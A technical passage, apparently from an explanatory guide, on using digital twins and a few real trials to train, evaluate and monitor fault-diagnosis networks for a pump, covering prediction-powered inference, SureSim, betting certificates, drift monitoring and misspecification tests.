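Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small set of real data to correct an estimate from a large set of predictions. Ruah and colleagues apply it to training. Instead of adding the real examples to the pile, they use them to measure how far the loss on simulated data is from the loss on real data. In a form that suits the pump, the corrected loss is

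$$L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_w(\tilde c_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell_w(c_j)-\ell_w(\tilde c_j)\big].$$

Here c is a real recording in a known operating condition and health state, c̃ is the twin's version of the same case, and ℓ is the loss on one case of a network with weights w. The large number N of simulated cases keeps the first average steady, and the n pairs of real and simulated cases correct its bias. If both sets of cases have the same mix of operating conditions and health states as future service, the corrected loss for any fixed network is right on average, even if the twin is poor.

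Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.20 on 40,000 simulated cases and network B has 0.25. On 50 paired cases, A's loss is 0.28 higher on the real recordings than on the simulated ones, and B's is 0.10 higher. Adding these differences to the averages gives corrected losses of 0.48 for A and 0.35 for B, so training should move towards B even though A has the lower loss in simulation.

The correction is noisy when there are few pairs. If the difference between real and simulated loss has a standard deviation of 0.7 across cases, 50 pairs give the correction a standard error of about 0.1. A large network can also memorize the 50 pairs. The minus sign in the formula then rewards it for doing badly on the twin's version of those cases, which lowers the corrected loss without improving the diagnosis. Engineers therefore need to limit the training and check the result on other real data.

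Ruah and colleagues report good performance with real data making up as little as 1 to 10% of the training set, but they note that engineers have to reserve some real data for the correction and can't use it to calibrate the twin. A variant called cross-prediction-powered inference avoids this by splitting the real data into several parts. It calibrates the twin on all but one part, measures the bias on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for both. In the beam-selection test, this variant did best, followed by the basic correction.

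The other weakness is that a single correction can fail if the twin's accuracy varies with the conditions. In a simulated city, a network learned to point an antenna's beam at receivers in different places. The twin was accurate where the antenna had a clear line of sight and poor behind buildings. With one correction for the whole city, the network made larger errors behind buildings than a network trained only on the real data. Separate corrections for the two kinds of location reduced the errors throughout the city. The pump's engineers could likewise use one correction below 1,200 revolutions and another above, but they would need labelled cases from both ranges.

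### The 2026 bearing study

Wang and colleagues combined several of these methods in their 2026 bearing study. They argue that the mismatch differs between fault types, so no single adjustment can correct it for all of them. They first train the network on simulated bearing signals. A program trained by reinforcement learning then shifts and scales the simulated features step by step. Its reward increases as the simulated features get closer to the real ones, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, and as the features of different health states move further apart. Finally, they fine-tune the network on real healthy recordings and a mixture of real and simulated faults.

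They tested six versions on recordings of bearings that ran until they failed.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random initial features, then fine-tuning | 79.1% |
| Features learned from simulated data, then fine-tuning | 80.3% |
| The same, with ordinary discrepancy matching | 82.0% |
| Alignment by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning | 88.1% |
| The same, with additional loss terms | 89.1% |
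| Full method, with class weights | 90.5% |

Replacing ordinary matching with reinforcement learning gave the largest gain, 6.2 percentage points. This was much larger than the gain from simulated pretraining, but with only one random seed, it is unclear how much of it a repeat run would reproduce.

The method also needs a lot of real data, even though it is meant for scarce faults. In all six versions, 45% of the fault examples were real and labelled. Wang and colleagues did not include a network trained on those real examples alone, so the table can't show whether the simulated faults helped, or by how much.

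The paper describes its corrections as specific to each type of fault, but its formula does not support this:

$$f_{\text{new}}=\Delta\sigma\cdot f+\Delta\mu$$

Here f is the feature of a simulated example, Δσ is the scaling and Δμ is the shift. As described, the scaling and shift can change from batch to batch but are the same for every fault in a batch. The program sets four numbers at each step. There are also four health states, but according to the paper each number applies across all the features. The program sets the numbers using the means and standard deviations of whole batches, and the discrepancy in its reward pools the faults. Only the term that keeps the health states apart uses the labels.

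One scale and one shift can close gaps that differ between faults only if the real features have a straight-line relationship to the simulated ones. Suppose three faults have simulated features of 1, 2 and 3. If the real features are 3, 5 and 7, doubling the simulated values and adding 1 corrects all three. No single scale and shift would correct all three if the real features were 3, 7 and 5.

The study's measurements suggest that its gaps followed such a pattern. Along the main axis of variation, the peaks of the simulated and real features were 1.23 to 1.24 apart for all three faults, so almost the same shift suited each one. Afterwards the peaks were less than 0.01 apart, and the overlap between simulated and real features had risen from at most 0.038 to between 0.48 and 0.96. The match improved, but this isn't evidence that each fault was treated separately. The researchers had labels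 for the real faults, so they could have calculated a separate shift and scale for each fault directly as a useful baseline.

Tests on other bearings also cast doubt on how much the alignment helped. In the frozen-feature tests described earlier, aligned features scored 85.5% on the public bearing dataset and 77.8% on the team's own slow bearing, slightly below the unaligned features in both cases. This is roughly what to expect from a common shift and scale, because the linear classifier trained on top can undo both. The improvement on other machines came with fine-tuning on real faults, after which the scores rose to 92.8% and 79.7%.

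### Choosing a method for the data available

The pump's engineers have two years of healthy recordings and a handful of faults. They can use some of the healthy recordings to calibrate the twin, then train the network on a range of plausible twins, with extra variation where they have no measurements. Ordinary feature matching would be a poor choice because there are so few real faults. Fine-tuning on one or two of the labelled faults might help, but the engineers couldn't then use those faults to test the network.

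| Real data available | Method | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domain randomization | The ranges contain the real machine, and the simulator includes the physics that matters | A missing mechanism is missing from every version, or wide ranges make faults look like normal variation |
| A few measurements | Training on plausible twins | The equations are right and the prior is reasonable | All the twins share the same error |
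| Many unlabelled recordings | Feature matching by discrepancy or discriminator | The health states occur in the same proportions in both groups, and each state matches its own counterpart | Many false alarms when real faults are rare, or real faults matched with simulated healthy machines |
| A few labelled examples of each state | Fine-tuning | The examples represent the whole operating range | The network fits those examples and gets worse in other conditions |
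| A larger labelled set | Mixing real and simulated data | The simulated data are accurate enough to add information | Simulator errors outweigh the real data, or the network uses signs of simulation as a shortcut |
| Labelled real cases that the twin can reproduce | Corrected training loss | The paired cases have the same mix as future service | Too few pairs, or one correction for conditions in which the twin's error differs |

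## Estimating real performance from a few real trials

Once the engineers have trained the network, they need to know how well it works on the real pump. They can run thousands of simulated tests overnight, but each real test takes about an hour and requires a pump with a known fault. Several recent methods combine the two kinds of test to learn more from each real one.

### Why a simulated score isn't enough

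Suppose the network correctly diagnoses 74% of 5,000 faults simulated in the twin, and the engineers want to know its success rate on real faults. The 95% confidence interval for the rate in the twin is 74% plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points, and more simulations would narrow it. The real rate could still be 20% or 95%, because simulated data alone puts no limit on the difference between the two rates.

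One solution is to assume a limit on the gap between simulated and real performance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe an earlier method of this kind and note that its result is valid only if the assumed limit is correct. If the pump's engineers assume a gap of at most 15 points, they can put the real rate between about 58% and 90%. If the gap is actually 30 points, that range is wrong, and more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

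Paired trials directly measure the gap between simulated and real performance by running the same test case once on the real system and once in simulation. For example, engineers might fit a damaged bearing to a spare pump, run the pump at 1,350 revolutions per minute and 60% flow, and check whether the network diagnoses the fault correctly from the recording. They then simulate the same fault under the same conditions and check the network's diagnosis from the simulated data.

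### SureSim step by step

SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses prediction-powered inference, the idea behind the corrected training loss, to measure a finished network. It has five steps:

1. Decide which mix of real cases the estimate should describe, and draw many cases from it independently.
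2. Reproduce every case in simulation and score the network on each, from 0 to 1.
3. Pick n of the cases at random and run those on the real system as well.
4. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs, and add this correction to the average simulated score.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the result.

If Y is a real score, f is the simulated score for the same case, and N is the number of further simulations, a simple version of the estimate is

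$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the network is right in 60% of 50 trials on the real pump and in 70% of the paired simulations of those trials. The twin overestimates accuracy by 10 points in these trials. The network is right in 74% of the 5,000 further simulations, so the corrected estimate is 74 − 10, or 64%. SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulations in the simulated average, which hardly changes the result here.

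The estimate is higher than the 60% that the engineers saw on the real pump because it corrects for the difficulty of the cases they tested. The network did worse in simulation on the 50 paired cases than on the other 5,000, which suggests that the engineers happened to draw slightly harder cases for the real tests.

The estimate's precision depends on how often the real and simulated results agree case by case. The two digital twins below have the same averages.

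| | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both | 28 | 21 |
| Correct only in simulation | 7 | 14 |
| Correct only in reality | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong in both | 13 | 6 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Corrected estimate | 64% ± 11.5 points | 64% ± 18.6 points |

The 50 real trials alone would give 60% ± 13.6 points. Twin A makes the estimate about as precise as 70 real trials would without it. Twin B makes the estimate less precise, as if the engineers had thrown away almost half of their real trials. More simulations would not help much in either case, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

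These intervals are approximate and work best with many trials. SureSim uses a stricter procedure whose guarantee holds for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits, but its intervals are usually somewhat wider.

### When simulation helps

Each difference Y − f contains the random variation of both the real and the simulated result. The part that they share cancels out and the rest adds up:

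$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across cases. With plenty of simulations, the correction improves on real trials alone only if this variance is smaller than σ_Y². That requires ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y), which is one half if σ_f and σ_Y are equal. The correlation is 0.62 for twin A and zero for twin B.

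Engineers can make use of a weaker correlation by giving the simulation less weight. They start from the average of the real trials and add only a fraction λ of the difference between the two simulated averages:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{further}}-\bar f_{\text{paired}})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier estimate, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The best λ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. Compared with λ = 0, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and f, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the variance by 9%. For twin A, the best λ is 0.67 and the estimate becomes 62.7% ± 10.6 points.

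The engineers have to estimate that weight from the same few pairs, however, and errors in it add variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the weighting is worthwhile. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation must be greater than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}},$$

which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 10. Success-or-failure results need a longer formula, but Mani and colleagues suggest this one as a rule of thumb. The penalty for using a useless simulator is small, about 2% more variance with 50 pairs.

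The more serious problem is overconfidence. When the same pairs are used to set the weight and compute the interval, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than real data alone, even if the estimate has become worse. In a test with 20 labelled protein measurements and good predictions, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals. Splitting the pairs in half and using each half to set the weight for the other largely fixed the problem. This split also raises the required correlation, to 0.21 for 50 pairs.

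### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They built simulated copies of about 120 real objects, each from a single image. They gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. They evaluated two controllers. One was trained on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they trained further on seven objects.

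| Test (60 pairs each) | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The gain in precision is useful but modest. For the tomato controller, SureSim reduced the width of a 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. To get this correlation, the team used the same random seed for the real and simulated controllers, simulated each real trial 20 times from slightly different starting positions, and averaged the scores. The pump's engineers could do something similar by simulating each paired case with several samples of sensor noise.

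In the third test, the arm nearly always succeeded from the easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few cases in which it did worse. The differences between real and simulated scores therefore varied twice as much as the real scores, and SureSim did no better than real trials alone. A diagnostic network that is right 98% of the time would have the same problem, because the twin would have to predict its rare errors.

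SureSim's guarantee also requires the additional simulations to come from the same mix of cases as the real trials. In these experiments, the additional simulations used different objects, from a library of more than 2,100 digital models, because there is no large collection of real objects with matching models. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 0.772 on the library objects and 0.820 on the digital copies of the real ones. The library objects may be harder, in which case the estimate partly reflects performance on objects outside the real test set.

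Engineers can't always reproduce a real case in the twin, for example if nobody recorded the water temperature. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matching simulation with a neural network that predicts the real score. The network can learn from simulations, tests of earlier controllers and data from other machines. Engineers then measure its average error on real trials that weren't used to train it, and correct for that error as in SureSim. The correction removes the network's bias only if those trials come from the conditions of future use. In tests on driving and robot arms, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, which makes an interval about 22% narrower.

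### Certificates based on betting

Chen and Weng use simulations in a different way and don't need pairs. They calculate a performance certificate, an interval that contains the real average with a stated probability, by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of that average. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After a real trial with score y, the bet against a candidate value m changes the wealth by the factor

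$$1+\lambda\,(y-m),$$

where the gambler has to choose the stake λ before seeing y. Suppose the candidate is a 90% success rate and the stake is −1. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and each failure by 1.9. If the rate really is 90%, the wealth stays the same on average. After nine successes and seven failures, it would be about 35. For 95% confidence, the method rejects any candidate once the wealth reaches 20, because the chance of ever getting that far against the true value is at most 5%. The certificate covers all the candidates that remain.

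Simulators help the program choose the stakes. Each simulator supplies an average score and a variance, and the program gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far. Only real results change the wealth, so a bad simulator can make the certificate wider but not invalid. Engineers can check the certificate after every trial and stop once it is narrow enough. The main assumptions are that the trials are independent, come from the same mix of conditions and have scores with known limits.

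Chen and Weng report certificates 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. The reduction fell to 32% with up to 30 trials and 10% with up to 10. The average excludes SureSim, which they could apply in only one of their experiments with physical robots, a test of how accurately a humanoid robot followed joystick commands. They report narrower certificates than SureSim's in that test.

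It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from simulating robots. Two sets of older test results had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used collections of made-up probability distributions instead. In the humanoid test, three versions of a physics simulator narrowed the certificate faster at the start than much larger collections of made-up distributions, but did about as well overall. A wide range of reasonable guesses may provide most of the benefit. The method uses only each simulator's average and variance, so it gains nothing from a twin's ability to predict which individual cases will fail. SureSim is the better choice for such a twin if the engineers can run the same cases in simulation and on the real robot.

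### Predicting a score and preserving a ranking

A twin can rank networks correctly even if it gets their scores wrong. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best network, but not to decide whether it is fit for use. Suppose three versions of the pump's network diagnose 90, 85 and 80% of faults correctly in simulation, and 62, 57 and 52% on the real pump. If the factory requires 80%, all three meet the requirement in simulation, but none does on the real pump.

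*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested both abilities with a digital twin of the SO-101, a cheap robot arm that moves household objects as instructed. The first experiment compared 906 simulated attempts with 906 real ones that used the same instructions and objects. The success rate was 45% in simulation and 61% in reality. Across 15 conditions (five kinds of task at three levels of object familiarity), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The twin was therefore good at showing which conditions were hard.

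The 16-point difference doesn't measure the twin's bias, because the two networks had the same design but different training data. One learned from real demonstrations and was tested on the real arm. The other learned from simulated data, about half as much, and was tested in the twin. Hickok acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the training.

Simulated and real results can also correlate strongly across conditions but weakly across individual cases. The matched attempts had the same outcome 66% of the time, compared with 49% expected by chance, and their correlation was only 0.36. That would be too low to use SureSim's correction at full weight. Differences in training data and in the objects' positions explain some of the disagreement.

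The second experiment was a fairer test of the twin. Hickok ran the same five systems in the twin and on the real arm, with the same 45 arrangements of objects. Four were networks trained without real data from this arm. The fifth was an agent that used the language model GPT-6.1 Sol to write code and left the grasping to one of the four networks. The variances below follow from Hickok's counts of successes and matching outcomes.

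| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Variance of real results | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 84% | 64% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A twin can rank networks perfectly and still be of little use for estimating their scores. This twin put all five networks in the right order but overestimated their success by 9 to 31 points. For three of them, the differences between paired twin and real results varied more than the real results, so a full correction based on these pairs would have given a less precise estimate than the real trials alone.

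The last three systems in the ranking succeeded 11, 8 and 7 times out of 45 on the real arm, and another 45 attempts could easily change their order. Hickok suggests reading simulated success rates as upper bounds, but that is risky for a new system because the evidence comes from five systems and one twin. Even in this evidence, Galaxea 0.5 did slightly better in reality on one kind of task, with six successes out of nine compared with five in simulation.

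Results from other simulators are mixed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a learned world model to estimate the success rates of six controllers over 90 matched sessions, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulators with 1,115 new real trials and, as Hickok recounts, found that the well-known simulator SIMPLER agreed only weakly with the real ranking. That study ran each controller only five times per task and variation on the real robot, so its real ranking was uncertain too.

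Ranking controllers in simulation is attractive because comparing them on real hardware takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each controller. In *JoyAI-Sim*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend screening candidates in simulation before a final physical test, but warn that a faulty automatic success check can change the simulated scores regardless of the controller's quality. The pump's engineers could compare ten versions of the network in the twin and then run real trials on the best two.

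### One average for many conditions

All of these intervals are for an average over the mix of conditions the engineers sampled, so they may no longer hold if the factory raises production and the pump spends more time at high speed.

Hickok's first experiment shows how much the mix of test conditions can affect the overall success rate. On the real arm, the network put a single familiar object in a bin in 155 of 160 attempts, but it failed all 12 attempts to clear four objects of unfamiliar types from the table. The easiest tasks had the most attempts, which raised the overall success rate to 61%, compared with 49% if each of the 15 conditions counted equally.

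An average also says little about the worst condition. A pump network that is right 60% of the time over ten equally common conditions might be right about 67% of the time in nine of them and never in the tenth. To find such a condition, the engineers could divide their 50 real trials equally, with five in each. For so few trials, the Wilson interval is a better approximation than the usual one. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses it for robot tests with 30 trials per task:

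$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 of 50, all conditions together | 46 to 72% |
| 3 of 5 in one condition | 23 to 88% |
| 5 of 5 in one condition | 57 to 100% |
| 0 of 5 in one condition | 0 to 43% |

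A network that succeeds in five out of five trials could still have a true success rate below 60%. Chance can also make a condition look bad. If the network were right 60% of the time in each of ten conditions, with five trials per condition, there would be a 60% chance that at least one condition scored one out of five or lower. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks, which gives an interval of about 10 percentage points either way. Running 100 trials in each of ten conditions would take 1,000 trials.

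Trials that resemble each other provide even less information. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose the pump's engineers fit ten damaged bearings and run five trials with each. If trials with the same bearing have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 trials provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

The engineers could use all 50 pairs to correct every condition if they assume that the twin has the same bias everywhere. If the network is right for 50% of simulated faults in hot water, subtracting the average bias of 10 points gives an estimate of 40%. But in Ruah and colleagues' simulated city, a single correction failed because the twin was much less accurate behind buildings. The pump's twin may likewise be much less accurate when hot water cavitates. If its bias there is 40 points, the real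 rate is 10%. Running 30 of the 50 real trials in hot water would reveal an error that large, but would make the estimate for the other conditions less precise.

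## Detecting unfamiliar conditions after deployment

The accuracy measured in real trials may stop applying as the factory raises production, the bearings wear and the sensors drift. Engineers can monitor for such changes automatically, but most of these monitors don't measure whether the network's answers are right.

### What each check can detect

An input check compares the pump's new readings with those the engineers used to train or test the network. A twin check feeds the pump's recorded speed, load and temperature into the digital twin and compares the twin's predictions with the sensor readings. An answer check compares the network's diagnoses with what technicians find when they open the pump.

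| Check | A change it can detect | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The pump runs faster than in any training data | A healthy worn pump vibrates as much as a faulty new one |
| Twin check | A resonance in the pipework that the twin leaves out | The network misreads signals that the twin predicts correctly |
| Answer check | Any change that makes the diagnoses worse | A recent change, because inspections are slow and few |

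An input check can't detect a change in what a reading means if the readings themselves look the same. In the earlier example, a vibration of 4 millimetres per second nearly always indicated a bearing fault in a freshly overhauled pump, but was normal after 15,000 hours. If two factories recorded identical signals, one from faulty bearings and the other from harmless wear, a program that received only those signals would have to give the same output for both. A twin of the freshly overhauled pump would predict 2 millimetres per second, so a reading of 4 would trigger the twin check's alarm, but someone would still have to open the pump to tell wear from a fault.

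*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper fingers had worn in a way that the camera couldn't show. A monitor that stayed fixed after deployment never raised an alarm, while one that kept learning did so after 3.5 seconds. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often continued learning helps.

Input checks also raise alarms over harmless changes. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared three monitors for a network that processes radio signals. The researchers set each monitor to raise false alarms 5% of the time on a reference type of radio channel, then changed the conditions. They counted a change as harmful if it multiplied the network's mean squared error by at least 1.5, and as harmless if it multiplied the error by at most 1.2.

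| What the monitor tracked | Alarms in harmful conditions | Alarms in harmless conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The network's error | 82% | 9% |
| Features inside the network | 58% | 34% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |

Averaging over five windows of data improved the error monitor's alarm rates to 96% in harmful conditions and 8% in harmless ones. But it raised the other two monitors' alarm rates in harmless conditions to 60% and 53%, because averaging makes any lasting difference easier to detect, whether or not it is harmful. Engineers could estimate the radio network's error without labels, but they have to inspect the pump to measure the error of the network that monitors it.

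If technicians open pumps only after an alarm, they will learn how many alarms are false but won't find the faults that the network misses. They should also inspect a random sample of pumps that the network calls healthy. If 100 such inspections find no faults, at most about 3% of "healthy" diagnoses are wrong, with 95% confidence. At one inspection per pump per month, a company would need over eight years to collect that evidence from one pump, but only two months with 50 similar pumps.

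### Measuring how unfamiliar a reading is

A common input check measures how far a reading's features lie from familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the features usually vary, and how they vary together:

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

Here f is the new reading's list of features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the familiar readings' features. Suppose the pump's network has two features with a correlation of 0.9, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both features of a new reading are 1.5, d² is 2.4. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, d² is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. If the features are normally distributed, only 1% of familiar readings have a d² above 9.2, so the engineers could set the alarm there.

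A check for unfamiliar conditions can work poorly if it compares new readings with simulated training data. In Wang and colleagues' bearing study, simulated and real features barely overlapped, so such a check would have flagged almost every real reading. The engineers would do better to compare new readings with recordings from the real trials, because they know how accurate the network was in those conditions.

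A check on the network's features can also miss a change in operating conditions. If the network has learned to ignore water temperature, the features of readings from a pump full of hot water may look normal. Comparing the recorded speed, load and temperature with the tested conditions would catch the change.

A two-sample test compares a window of recent readings with a reference set, for example by computing the maximum mean discrepancy between them. Engineers draw many windows of the same length from the reference set and set the alarm limit at the discrepancy that only 1% of them exceed. The test can detect a change in the spread or mix of readings even when each reading looks normal. It will also raise an alarm if the pump spends a week at one familiar speed instead of its usual mix of speeds.

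### False alarms and delay

A check that runs once a minute runs 1,440 times a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 14 false alarms a day, and operators will soon ignore it. To get one false alarm a month, engineers would need a rate of about 0.002%.

They could instead wait for several alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, two in a row would occur by chance about once a week, and three about once every two years. But if each check detects a real change half the time, waiting for three in a row raises the average detection delay from 2 minutes to 14. Checks a minute apart are also rarely independent. For example, an hour of unusually warm water could trigger 60 alarms in a row.

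Averaging readings over a longer window makes small changes easier to detect but delays the response to large ones. Suppose the pump's vibration averages 2 millimetres per second, and readings taken once a minute vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineers average the latest readings and set the limit so that 1% of checks raise a false alarm.

| Readings in the window | Chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 once the window is full | Delay until a check has an even chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 | The same delay for a rise of 2 |
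|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Never | 1 minute |
| 60 | 94% | About 36 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| 240 | Over 99% | About 72 minutes | About 9 minutes |

The delay occurs because old readings dilute the new ones. Engineers can run a short window with a high limit alongside a long one with a low limit, as long as they count the false alarms from both.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, needs no fixed window. It adds up errors until they become too large to be chance:

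$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

Here e is the latest error, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. If k is 0.5 and the alarm is set at a total of 5, a steady error of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about ten checks.

This works only if the errors follow a stable pattern when nothing is wrong. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of learned world models and got false alarms over 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the models' accuracy itself varied. It also found that monitors based on prediction error missed drift that swung equally in both directions. All of the drift was artificial, but the pump's engineers could easily get similar false alarms if their twin is less accurate on hot afternoons. To reduce them, they could divide each error by the typical error at that temperature.

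### Residuals between the twin and the sensors

The twin check uses residuals, which are the differences between sensor readings and the twin's predictions. Simon and Rinehart (2015), in *A Model-Based Anomaly Detection Approach for Analyzing Streaming Aircraft Engine Measurement Data*, combine the residuals r from an engine's sensors into one number, where R is the covariance matrix of the measurements:

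$$\text{WSSR}=r^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}r$$

For independent sensors, this means dividing each residual by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. If the pump's vibration is 0.4 above the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its current is 0.3 amperes above with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total is 4 + 1 = 5, which raises no alarm if the limit is 9.2. A vibration residual of 0.7 would bring the total to 13.25 and trigger an alarm.

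A digital twin that is always slightly wrong will trigger false alarms on a healthy machine. Engineers can prevent these by raising the alarm limit, but the higher limit hides small faults. Simon and Rinehart reduced this problem by fitting their model to healthy readings from the engine being monitored. In tests on a real engine with deliberately introduced faults, the better fit also improved detection.

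Comparing a machine with its own recent past also allows tighter alarm limits. Simon (2010) explains this for aircraft fleets in *An Integrated Architecture for On-Board Aircraft Engine Performance Trend Monitoring*. Suppose healthy pumps of one model vibrate at 1.5 to 3 millimetres per second. A single limit for all of them must be above 3, so the quietest pump's vibration could double without triggering an alarm. A rise of 0.5 would stand out if that pump were compared with its own level last month.

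A large residual may come from the machine, the sensor or the twin. Mertens and Denil point out that fault detection and twin validation use much the same comparison, but a mismatch is attributed to the machine in fault detection and to the model in twin validation. If ten pumps develop the same residual on the same day, a shared cause such as hot water is more likely than ten faults. If one accelerometer's reading jumps while the motor current and a second accelerometer stay normal, that accelerometer is the first thing to check.

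Few published methods help detect unfamiliar conditions after deployment. *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Lucio, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 core studies and found that most methods detect a deviation without locating its cause. None of the studies reported a false-alarm rate. The paper also cites an earlier review of more than 70 applications, only one of which included periodic evaluation once the twin was in use.

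### Silent errors in networks that infer parameters

Some networks estimate a system's parameters instead of giving a diagnosis. Engineers draw parameter values at random, simulate readings for each, and train the network to use the readings to assign a probability to every possible value. The network can then estimate, for example, the bearing damping of a new pump almost instantly.

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on simulated data with conventional sampling algorithms. When the simulator is wrong, a sampling algorithm that converges still gives the correct probabilities for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. A network that receives data unlike its training data may get even those probabilities wrong, and its output can look like a normal, confident estimate.

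Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed a warning test for such cases:

1. Part of the network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, called a learned summary. Training pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution.
2. After training, the researchers simulate more datasets and record their summaries.
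3. They calculate the maximum mean discrepancy between these summaries and those of the real data.
4. They repeat the comparison with new simulated data in place of the real data, to find the discrepancy that only 5% of these comparisons exceed. A larger discrepancy for the real data triggers a warning.

In one experiment, a neural network inferred the parameters of a model of human decisions from reaction times. The researchers contaminated 10% of the responses and compared the network's answers with those of a conventional sampler that used the same model and data.

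| Contamination | Difference from the sampler's answer | Discrepancy in the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Very slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast guesses and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The test's warning grew with the error, as engineers would want, but the test missed some errors when data was scarce. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then tested it on data from three other models that each lacked one component. The test detected the change in 99.8%, 79% and 63% of cases with a single time series, and in nearly all cases with five.

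The real German data passed the test, but this result is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the model was well specified. With one series, the test would miss the hardest of the three errors to detect 37% of the time, and it might miss other errors more often.

Summarizing the observations can discard evidence of an error in the simulation. In the simplest experiment, the network inferred two averages from 100 noisy observations. A two-number summary was enough for this task, but with it the test missed errors in the simulated noise and spread. The test detected these errors when the summary had four numbers, although the network's estimates also became less accurate when the simulation was wrong.

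The two-number network's estimates of the averages stayed fairly accurate. But a network can't widen its intervals to allow for noise that its summary doesn't reflect. If the real spread were twice the simulated spread, the network's 95% intervals would be half as wide as they should be and would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

The size of the discrepancy is also an unreliable guide to the size of the error. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and tested it on 5 to 9. The discrepancy rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the typical error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99. But of the five new digits, the 9 had the largest discrepancy and the smallest error. In a version where the network also received the digit's identity as input, extreme handwriting produced a larger error than the 9, although its discrepancy was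 only 0.17, compared with 2.47 for the 9.

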